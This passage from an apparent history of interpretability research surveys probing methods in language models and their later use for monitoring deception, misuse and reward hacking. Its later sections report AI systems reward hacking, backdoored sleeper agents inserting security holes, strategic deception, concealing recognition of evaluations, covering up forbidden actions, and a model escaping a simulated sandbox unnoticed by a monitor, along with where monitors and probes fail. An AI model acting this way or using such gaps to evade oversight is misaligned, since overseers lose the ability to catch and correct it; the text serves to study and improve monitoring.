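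Saliency has also helped people in at least one demanding task. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, published in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write story passages that described an injury but got past a classifier trained to catch such passages. A tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier's score and suggested replacements. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a passage that fooled the classifier, compared with 20 minutes without it. After the team retrained the classifier on such passages, the times rose to 26 and 44 minutes. The time saved can't all be credited to the highlighting, because the tool also suggested replacements. But the task suited highlighting well, because a contractor could change a highlighted word, see at once whether the score moved, and lose only a few seconds if the highlight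 was misleading.

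## 2016 to 2022: Language researchers test their own probes

Probes went through a similar examination at almost the same time as saliency maps. Researchers in natural language processing used probes to study what their models had learned about grammar. By 2018 they had found that probes could do nearly as well on networks whose layers had never been trained. They responded by training probes on random labels, developing new measures of success and, finally, testing whether a model uses the information that a probe can extract.

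### Probes as thermometers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) wanted to see what each layer of an image network contributes. They fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer's activations to predict the same classes as the network, without letting the probe influence the network's training. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

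No layer of a network can hold more information about the image than the layer before it, but the layers make the useful part easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout has at least as much information as the photograph, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

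According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), two groups of language researchers independently introduced linear probes for intermediate layers in the same year. Others had already applied linear classifiers to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Labels were easy to get because linguists had large collections of sentences annotated with parts of speech and grammatical structure. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) ran a broad suite of such tests on four recent models. The models did well on grammar, but on meaning they did only slightly better than word vectors that ignore context.

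### High scores on untrained networks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, studied encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They devised ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. For the tasks on tense and number, no target word appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing particular verbs or nouns. They also tested encoders with random weights. The accuracies for one type of encoder, in percent, were:

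| Task | Always guessing the commonest answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate English into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
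| Has someone replaced a word? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training the encoder made almost no difference on the tense task. One reason is that the "untrained" encoders still received trained word vectors, which reflect whether a verb is in the past or present. Another is that most sentences use only one tense. The main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so averaging the word vectors was enough to identify it. The last task is more puzzling because averaging barely beat chance, yet the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspected that something in the encoder's architecture was responsible, but left the explanation to later work.

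This result means something different from a saliency method's failure on a random network. A probe that detects tense in a random encoder's representations is correct, because the information is in them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the encoder learned about tense during training.

The random baseline is still useful, because it shows how much of a score needs explaining. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole grammatical trees, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away although it stands right next to it. Their probe learns a matrix B that transforms the activations h, and predicts the distance between words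 i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

In "dogs chase cats", both nouns are linked to the verb, so the tree distance is 1 from each noun to the verb and 2 between the nouns. If B sends "dogs" to (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distances between these points equal the tree distances.

The probe recovered up to 82.5% of the links in test sentences using activations from BERT, and 77.0% using those from ELMo, a slightly older language model. A random layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8%, and linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. The random layer did surprisingly well, but training added at least 17 points, which is much better evidence of learning than the tense result.

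Even a clear gain over a random network depends on the choice of probe. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that probing studies establish only whether a model encodes something in a form that a particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn to do the task itself. For example, it could predict whether a word is a noun or a verb by memorizing each word's usual label and identifying the word from its activation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can do this.

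Ordinary shuffled labels would miss the problem. If every occurrence of "dog" got its own random label, nothing that a probe memorized in training would help on new sentences, and even a very flexible probe would fall to chance. A control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same random label. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data.
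2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" is assigned "adverb", it is an adverb in both "I run" and "a long run".
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, using a linear probe and a multilayer probe, which is a small neural network. ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. The multilayer probe has more than a million, with 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer.

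| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 percentage points higher on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its slight advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorize. Reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and removed much of that capacity. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not help. Linear probes also memorize a lot, since they reached 71.2% accuracy on random tags. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the multilayer probe was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

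Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from a random layer on top of its word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was barely higher than the random layer's, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the random layer rely on word identity, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so probes there must use something closer to grammar. This is plausible, but selectivity measures only how easily a probe can memorize words, so it doesn't show how the probe solves the real task.

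Critics also doubted that memorizing should count against a probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out that people learn much of a language by memorizing words. They added that control tasks are unlike real language because they remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single fixed tag, so a simple lookup table gets every word from the training set right.

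*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed another problem with control tasks. Its probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The activations themselves identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires, so accuracy on random tags does not come entirely from the probe, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks.

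Researchers continue to use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey on AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. They are less suited to the probe in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which has little room to memorize because it is the difference between two average activations from one set of prompts and is tested on another. The paper still runs a random-label control, and it says its own subfield lacks the discipline of the earlier probing work.

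### How many bits does it take to send the labels?

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of their probes by hand to get a clear difference between real and random labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure instead. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total also includes the bits needed to describe it.

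One way to include this cost is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1)), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

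For example, a code for eight yes-or-no labels might use one bit for each of the first two. If a probe trained on those two gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two, they take 0.64 bits together. If a probe trained on all four then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the last four, they take 0.30 bits together. The total is 2.94 bits instead of 8. A probe that needed many more examples to find the pattern would produce a longer code, even if it eventually became just as accurate.

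Voita and Titov tested this on the real and random tags of Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's first layer, a multilayer probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The code lengths differed far more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the code was still much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. A second way of computing the code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. The code lengths barely changed between ten probe settings, but the order of the accuracies sometimes reversed.

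Description length also distinguished trained networks from random ones. In another part-of-speech experiment, a trained ELMo layer reached 97.8% accuracy and a random one 95.7%, but the random layer needed a code about 50% longer. The trained network's code wasn't always shorter, though. When the task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, ELMo's second layer had a shorter code than a random layer by the first method of calculating length (55 against 65 kilobits) but a slightly longer one by the second (56.8 against 54.3).

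### Activations contain no more information than the text

Pimentel and colleagues took a more radical view. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information the activations R contain about a label T, they argued, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. For English part-of-speech tags, the estimates were 3.61 bits for H(T) and 0.23 bits for H(T | R) with BERT's activations, so the activations provide an estimated 3.38 bits of information about the label.

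A probe can only give a lower bound on this information, because an imperfect probe leaves some of it unused. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations is no different from one that "just learns the task".

But a network computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, which says that processing cannot add information,

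I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If no two sentences have the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT under that assumption, which is mild because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

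By the same reasoning, a random network that keeps its sentences distinct holds exactly as much information about tense as a trained one, so high probe scores on untrained networks should not have been surprising. Gao's later point about monitoring, that activations give a detector no information that is missing from the text, is based on the same inequality.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fixed word vectors in eleven languages. BERT's activations yielded more information about part-of-speech tags in only five of them. In several others, the estimate for BERT was lower than for the word vectors. The true value can't be lower, because one can recover the word from its activation, so the probes had failed to extract all the information. On the grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most about 12%.

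Researchers who probe real networks therefore need to know both whether the information is there and how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues ended by recommending that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. Description length is one way to measure it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because researchers can easily game either one alone. Alain and Bengio's lion example illustrates the same concern with ease of extraction, since later layers can make information usable even though they can't add any.

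### Encoded or used?

Even information that is easy to extract from a model may play no part in what the model does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

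One type of model was trained only on past-tense pairs, so it didn't need to distinguish tenses. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from that model with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the model was trained on an equally large sample of mixed pairs. Results were similar for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model needed the property for its task.

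Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. They also built artificial tasks in which a property was added to the data as random noise, and probes still recovered it well above chance. A network may retain parts of its input just because training doesn't remove them.

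Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether a model uses a property by intervening on its activations, a method they called amnesic probing. As Jiang (2026) describes in *Refit the Probe*, the method relies on iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction it found from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then continues its computation with the altered activations. If its performance drops much more than when the researcher removes the same number of random directions, this is evidence that it relied on what was removed.

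Many researchers take a shortcut and remove only the first direction. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and both are 1 for past tense and 0 for present. A probe that reads the first number has the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and a new probe can read the tense from the second number. The model will perform worse if its later layers use the first number, but not if they use the second. In both cases the activation still contains the tense, so the experiment can't show whether the model needs it.

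Jiang found this in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. Removing directions until linear probes failed reduced the accuracy of two pretrained language models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. In some cases, removing only one direction had made the same information look irrelevant.

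Full removal has faults too. As Jiang acknowledges, it hides a property only from linear probes, so the model may still have access to it in another form. The removed directions may also carry other information. If past-tense sentences in the data come mostly from novels, erasing tense will also erase some information about style, and the comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out. Removing many directions is also damaging in itself. On the bracket task, removing even random directions began to hurt performance after about 32 of 128.

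Errors can also arise after the removal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, notes that a network may have several pathways that can each do a task. If the removal disables one pathway and another takes over, the property looks unimportant even though the model normally uses it. Changing a property instead of removing it can cause the opposite error. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a set of directions altered the output through a normally dormant pathway, so the model seemed to use a feature that it doesn't.

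### Two debates with few connections

The probing and saliency debates took up similar problems in a similar order:

| Problem | Saliency maps | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Results on random networks | Nie and colleagues, 2018; Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Conneau and colleagues, 2018; Hewitt and Manning, 2019 |
| Random labels | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 |
| Objections to the tests | Yona and Greenfeld, 2021; Binder and colleagues, 2022 | Pimentel and colleagues, 2020; *Probing via Prompting*, 2022 |
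| Does passing mean the result is useful or relevant? | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 and 2022 | Ravichander and colleagues, 2020; Elazar and colleagues, 2021 |

In their random-label tests, Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network, whereas Hewitt and Liang retrained only the probe, because the probe might have learned the task by itself.

The two groups of researchers hardly overlapped, and neither seems to have paid much attention to the other. Hewitt and Manning, Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov, and Pimentel and colleagues did not cite the 2018 saliency paper. Most of the few links between the debates involve Alain and Bengio. In a revised version of their paper, they discuss the DeconvNet and relevance propagation, and remark that the human user must judge whether the region a heatmap highlights makes sense. Adebayo and colleagues cited Alain and Bengio's result on untrained networks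 in the 2018 workshop paper. Alain and Bengio also cited a well-known study of networks that memorize random labels, as did Hewitt and Liang. Moritz Hardt co-wrote both that study and the 2018 saliency paper.

Later surveys cover both saliency maps and probes. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) cite the saliency tests as evidence of the limitations of methods that score input tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists failures of both saliency maps and probes, and credits Conneau and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning, and Ravichander and colleagues with anticipating the random-network tests it recommends for the whole field.

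## 2022 to 2026: Probes become tools for auditing and monitoring

When language researchers probed for nouns and verb tenses, a mistaken conclusion did little harm outside the research literature. From 2022 on, other researchers trained probes to detect truth, deception and dangerous requests, and by 2026 Google and OpenAI were using probes to monitor deployed models. The mathematics of probes had hardly changed since Alain and Bengio, but labels were harder to get and errors were more harmful.

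### Truth, honesty and sleeper agents

A truth probe would be most useful on questions where the model knows more than its users, and those are the questions nobody can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore did without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

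(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other feature that flips when the answer flips, such as whether a particular person would agree.

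In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell went back to training probes on labeled data, but their probes failed on negated sentences. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cite that failure as their reason for relying mainly on test data that differed from the training data.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used directions in activation space to control a model's behavior as well as to detect concepts. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in a concept such as honesty and extracted a direction from the differences between the activations. Projecting a new activation onto the honesty direction gives an honesty score, and adding the direction to the activations (steering) makes the model behave more honestly.

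Steering can test whether a model uses what a probe reads. If adding the probe's direction changes what the model does, the model seems to use it. The direction that detects a behaviour best may not be the one that steers it best, however. Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of finding directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. For deception, logistic regression produced the better detector and the difference between average activations produced the better steering direction. For sycophancy, deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer, the pattern reversed. So a developer who deploys one direction and runs the steering test on another has not shown that the model uses the deployed one.

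In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a probe to predict when a model would misbehave. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* studied models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the team ran the model on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the team had used no examples of that behaviour to build it.

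This is a claim about future behaviour, so the team could check it by letting the model act. However, Anthropic had trained the misbehaviour into the models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledged that this may have made the state unusually easy to read. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have a direction that a probe could read as easily.

### How to build a deception probe

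Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built the deception probe that later studies most often copy. They used Llama 3.3 70B, and Bajwa and Poesio repeated the recipe on their smaller model:

1. Take a set of true facts. Bajwa and Poesio used 306 from Azaria and Mitchell's collection.
2. Turn each fact into two conversations. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant starts to state it.
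3. Remove the last five words of the assistant's answer. "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" could still have a true or a false ending.
4. Keep only the activations for the words of the unfinished answer. In the Pluto example, that leaves 7 of 56 tokens. The system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe that saw those tokens could just read the label.
5. Rescale each number in the activations to have mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a logistic regression. It looks for weights w and a constant b such that the probability of deception, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), is high for the deceptive copies and low for the honest ones. A penalty on large weights limits memorization.
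6. Score every token of a new answer and average the scores.

Averaging, the last step, is one of several ways of pooling, or turning the token scores into one score for the whole answer. If four tokens score −1, 0, 3 and 2, averaging gives 1, taking the last score gives 2 and taking the highest gives 3. Averaging suits a state that persists throughout an answer, but it can hide a lie that takes up only a few words.

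Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the score threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception. At this threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, which included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The team still judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence, and later tests under changed conditions gave much worse results.

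The threshold guarantees few false alarms only on ordinary chat. An auditor will mostly look at conversations where deception would be tempting, and honest answers there may set off false alarms more often.

The training pairs also can't show whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or merely a record of the instruction to deceive. The two unfinished answers contain identical words, so the probe can't distinguish them by their wording. But in a language model, each token's activations can depend on everything before it, so the activations for "Pluto" can carry traces of the word "deceptive" in the system prompt.

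Carefully chosen examples can rule out some wrong explanations of what a probe detects in advance. For their sycophancy probe, Bajwa and Poesio used conversations in which a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees or disagrees. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify all of these as sycophantic.

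### Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, and their results are easier to check. The hard part is the variety of real traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and conversations, but users can send Gemini up to a million tokens at once, such as several code repositories with a question attached.

A linear probe that averages over tokens fails on such prompts because the harmless tokens pull the average down. Suppose a harmful request of ten tokens scores 5 per token, and every harmless token scores −0.1. If the request arrives with 40 harmless tokens, the average is (50 − 4)/50 = 0.92. With 990 harmless tokens, it is (50 − 99)/1,000 = −0.05, which is below a threshold of zero.

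Attention probes learn which tokens to weight more heavily. For the transformed activation y_j of each token, the probe computes a value v·y_j and a weight proportional to exp(q·y_j), where v and q are both learned in training. It then takes the weighted average of the values, and the full version adds up several such averages. If q·y is 5 for one suspicious token and 0 for the others, the suspicious token has a raw weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each of the others has a raw weight of 1. The suspicious token gets 60% of the total weight among 99 harmless tokens, but less than 0.02% among 900,000. Attention probes are therefore subject to the same dilution, but at longer input lengths.

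Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens and almost certainly raise an alarm. One of the designs Kramár and colleagues tested had this problem. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. They selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

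The table shows some of their error rates in percent. The second row is an earlier Anthropic design that keeps a running average, giving each new token half the weight, and outputs the highest value the average reaches. In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads and judges the request.

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
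|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

On short attacks, the selected probe was only about five percentage points better than the simplest one, so testing only on short prompts would have given little reason to prefer it. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked well, but training cost 22 times as much.

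To choose thresholds and compare detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This makes sense for a product in which nearly all requests are harmless. By this measure, the selected probe's error was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%. Despite its low average error, the probe missed more than two in five attacks disguised as stories. The team also reports that its techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

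The probe does better as a filter in front of a language model. Requests with very low scores pass, those with very high scores are flagged, and the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the team sent 8% of requests to Gemini, the combined system had lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

This is the most thorough validation that any developer has published for a probe in production. It deliberately uses test data that differ from the training data, includes harmless requests that resemble attacks, and compares the probes with a black-box baseline. According to Kramár and colleagues, the findings informed probes that now protect user-facing versions of Gemini. But the published error rates are for the research probes, and the deployed probes may have higher or lower rates.

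### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic had worked on the same problem with classifiers that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. Its first versions were separate language models that were effective but took a lot of compute to run. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed that the classifier reuse activations from the model already answering the user. The running average in the table comes from their work.

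*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines such probes with a separate classifier. Lightweight detectors screen all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a stage that uses more computation. The paper reports that the system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly research digest, concludes from both this work and Google's that adding a probe can reduce computation and errors at once.

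The claim again concerns the content of the conversation, and a test by determined attackers is hard to pass. But the results are for the whole system, so they don't show how many attacks the probe would have caught alone. The paper calls the system "production-grade", a claim about readiness that is weaker than Google's statement that its probes are in use.

### Watching agents at work

Probes can look for misbehaving models as well as dangerous users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, "Layer 0". Above them are a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. The system aims to intervene before an incident escalates.

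OpenAI evaluates this system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current traffic, and having testers try to evade it. Recorded incidents are especially valuable because they really happened, but they are biased towards the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed. As with Anthropic's classifiers, a good result for the whole system would not show what the probes contribute.

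Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. The definition is broad and includes both copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which a conscientious programmer might also do.

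Goodfire built the probe from the difference between average activations on simple artificial code examples. To find out what the resulting direction means, the company searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test, and another described an image-processing program that hid information it would need later.

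These passages make it unlikely that the direction tracks an incidental feature of the code examples. But their writers were discussing cheating rather than doing it, so the probe may react to the subject itself. It could then flag an agent that reads an article about cheating or warns its user against it. The right test would therefore include many harmless conversations about cheating.

Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and that they work well outside their training data. The language model is the right baseline, but these are a vendor's results for its own method. The use Goodfire has in mind, pausing a training run when a probe detects cheating, is still a research project.

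### Internal evidence in release audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, the other safety results would be misleading. Such recognition is part of the model's internal state, and nobody had labels for it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which is not a probe, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In the audit, some descriptions indicated that Claude took the situation to be an evaluation, although Claude's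 own text did not mention this.

Unlike a probe, this method does not require the auditor to name the concept in advance. But training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, whether or not it is true. Fluent English is also persuasive, as the sharp pictures from Guided Backpropagation were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

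Anthropic now also uses evidence from models' internals to investigate incidents. Lindsey mentions cases where AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Why demand rose by late 2026

One reason to monitor with probes is that they cost little to run. A second language model of similar size can double the cost of every request, while Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by McKenzie and colleagues on high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice, in which a probe rivalled specially trained language models with up to a million times less computation.

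Some probes require extra computation for each check. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested one such variant at OpenAI, which first asks the model about the property and then probes the resulting activations.

Cost matters more as agents produce more text. Goodfire points out that one of Anthropic's security incident investigations covered 481 million transcripts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, and it describes the computing cost as significant.

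The other reason is that the main alternative is getting weaker. Models that reason step by step usually write their reasoning down, and developers have other models read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, argued that this was a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity. By late 2026 there was evidence of decline. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argued that the company was still playing down the loss.

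Astra's design may be part of the reason. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of the model uses recurrent depth, which sends activations through the same layers several times. This lets the model do more computation before it writes the next word, and safety experts worried that less of its reasoning would appear in the text.

On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published test results together with its primer on monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6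 minutes.

In another test, models tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

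These results show that reading a model's text and actions reveals less than it used to, which makes a working probe more valuable, but they don't show that probes work. In its primer, AISI writes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are "poorly understood".

A day later, Anthropic published its new priorities. Lindsey explains that the interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, and now prefers research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives Mythos 5.2 as an example of the growth in reasoning that models don't write out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

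### The same attractions as saliency maps, and some new ones

Like saliency maps in the 2010s, probes need little compute and don't require changing the model. In both cases, people wanted to see inside networks before there was an agreed way to check what they saw. Security incidents have created demand for monitoring, much as European data protection rules created demand for explanations.

People adopted saliency maps largely because the pictures looked right. A misuse probe outputs a number, and nobody trusts that number until someone compares it with labels. Google therefore had to publish error rates, including some high ones. Deception probes and written descriptions of activations are more like saliency maps, because their labels are doubtful and a plausible result can again be mistaken for a correct one.

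Errors also have different consequences for probes than for saliency maps. A doctor could ignore a misleading heatmap and still use the network's prediction. A probe in production helps decide whether a user gets an answer, so customers will complain about its false alarms. Nobody complains about the attacks it misses, so developers will learn about them late or never.

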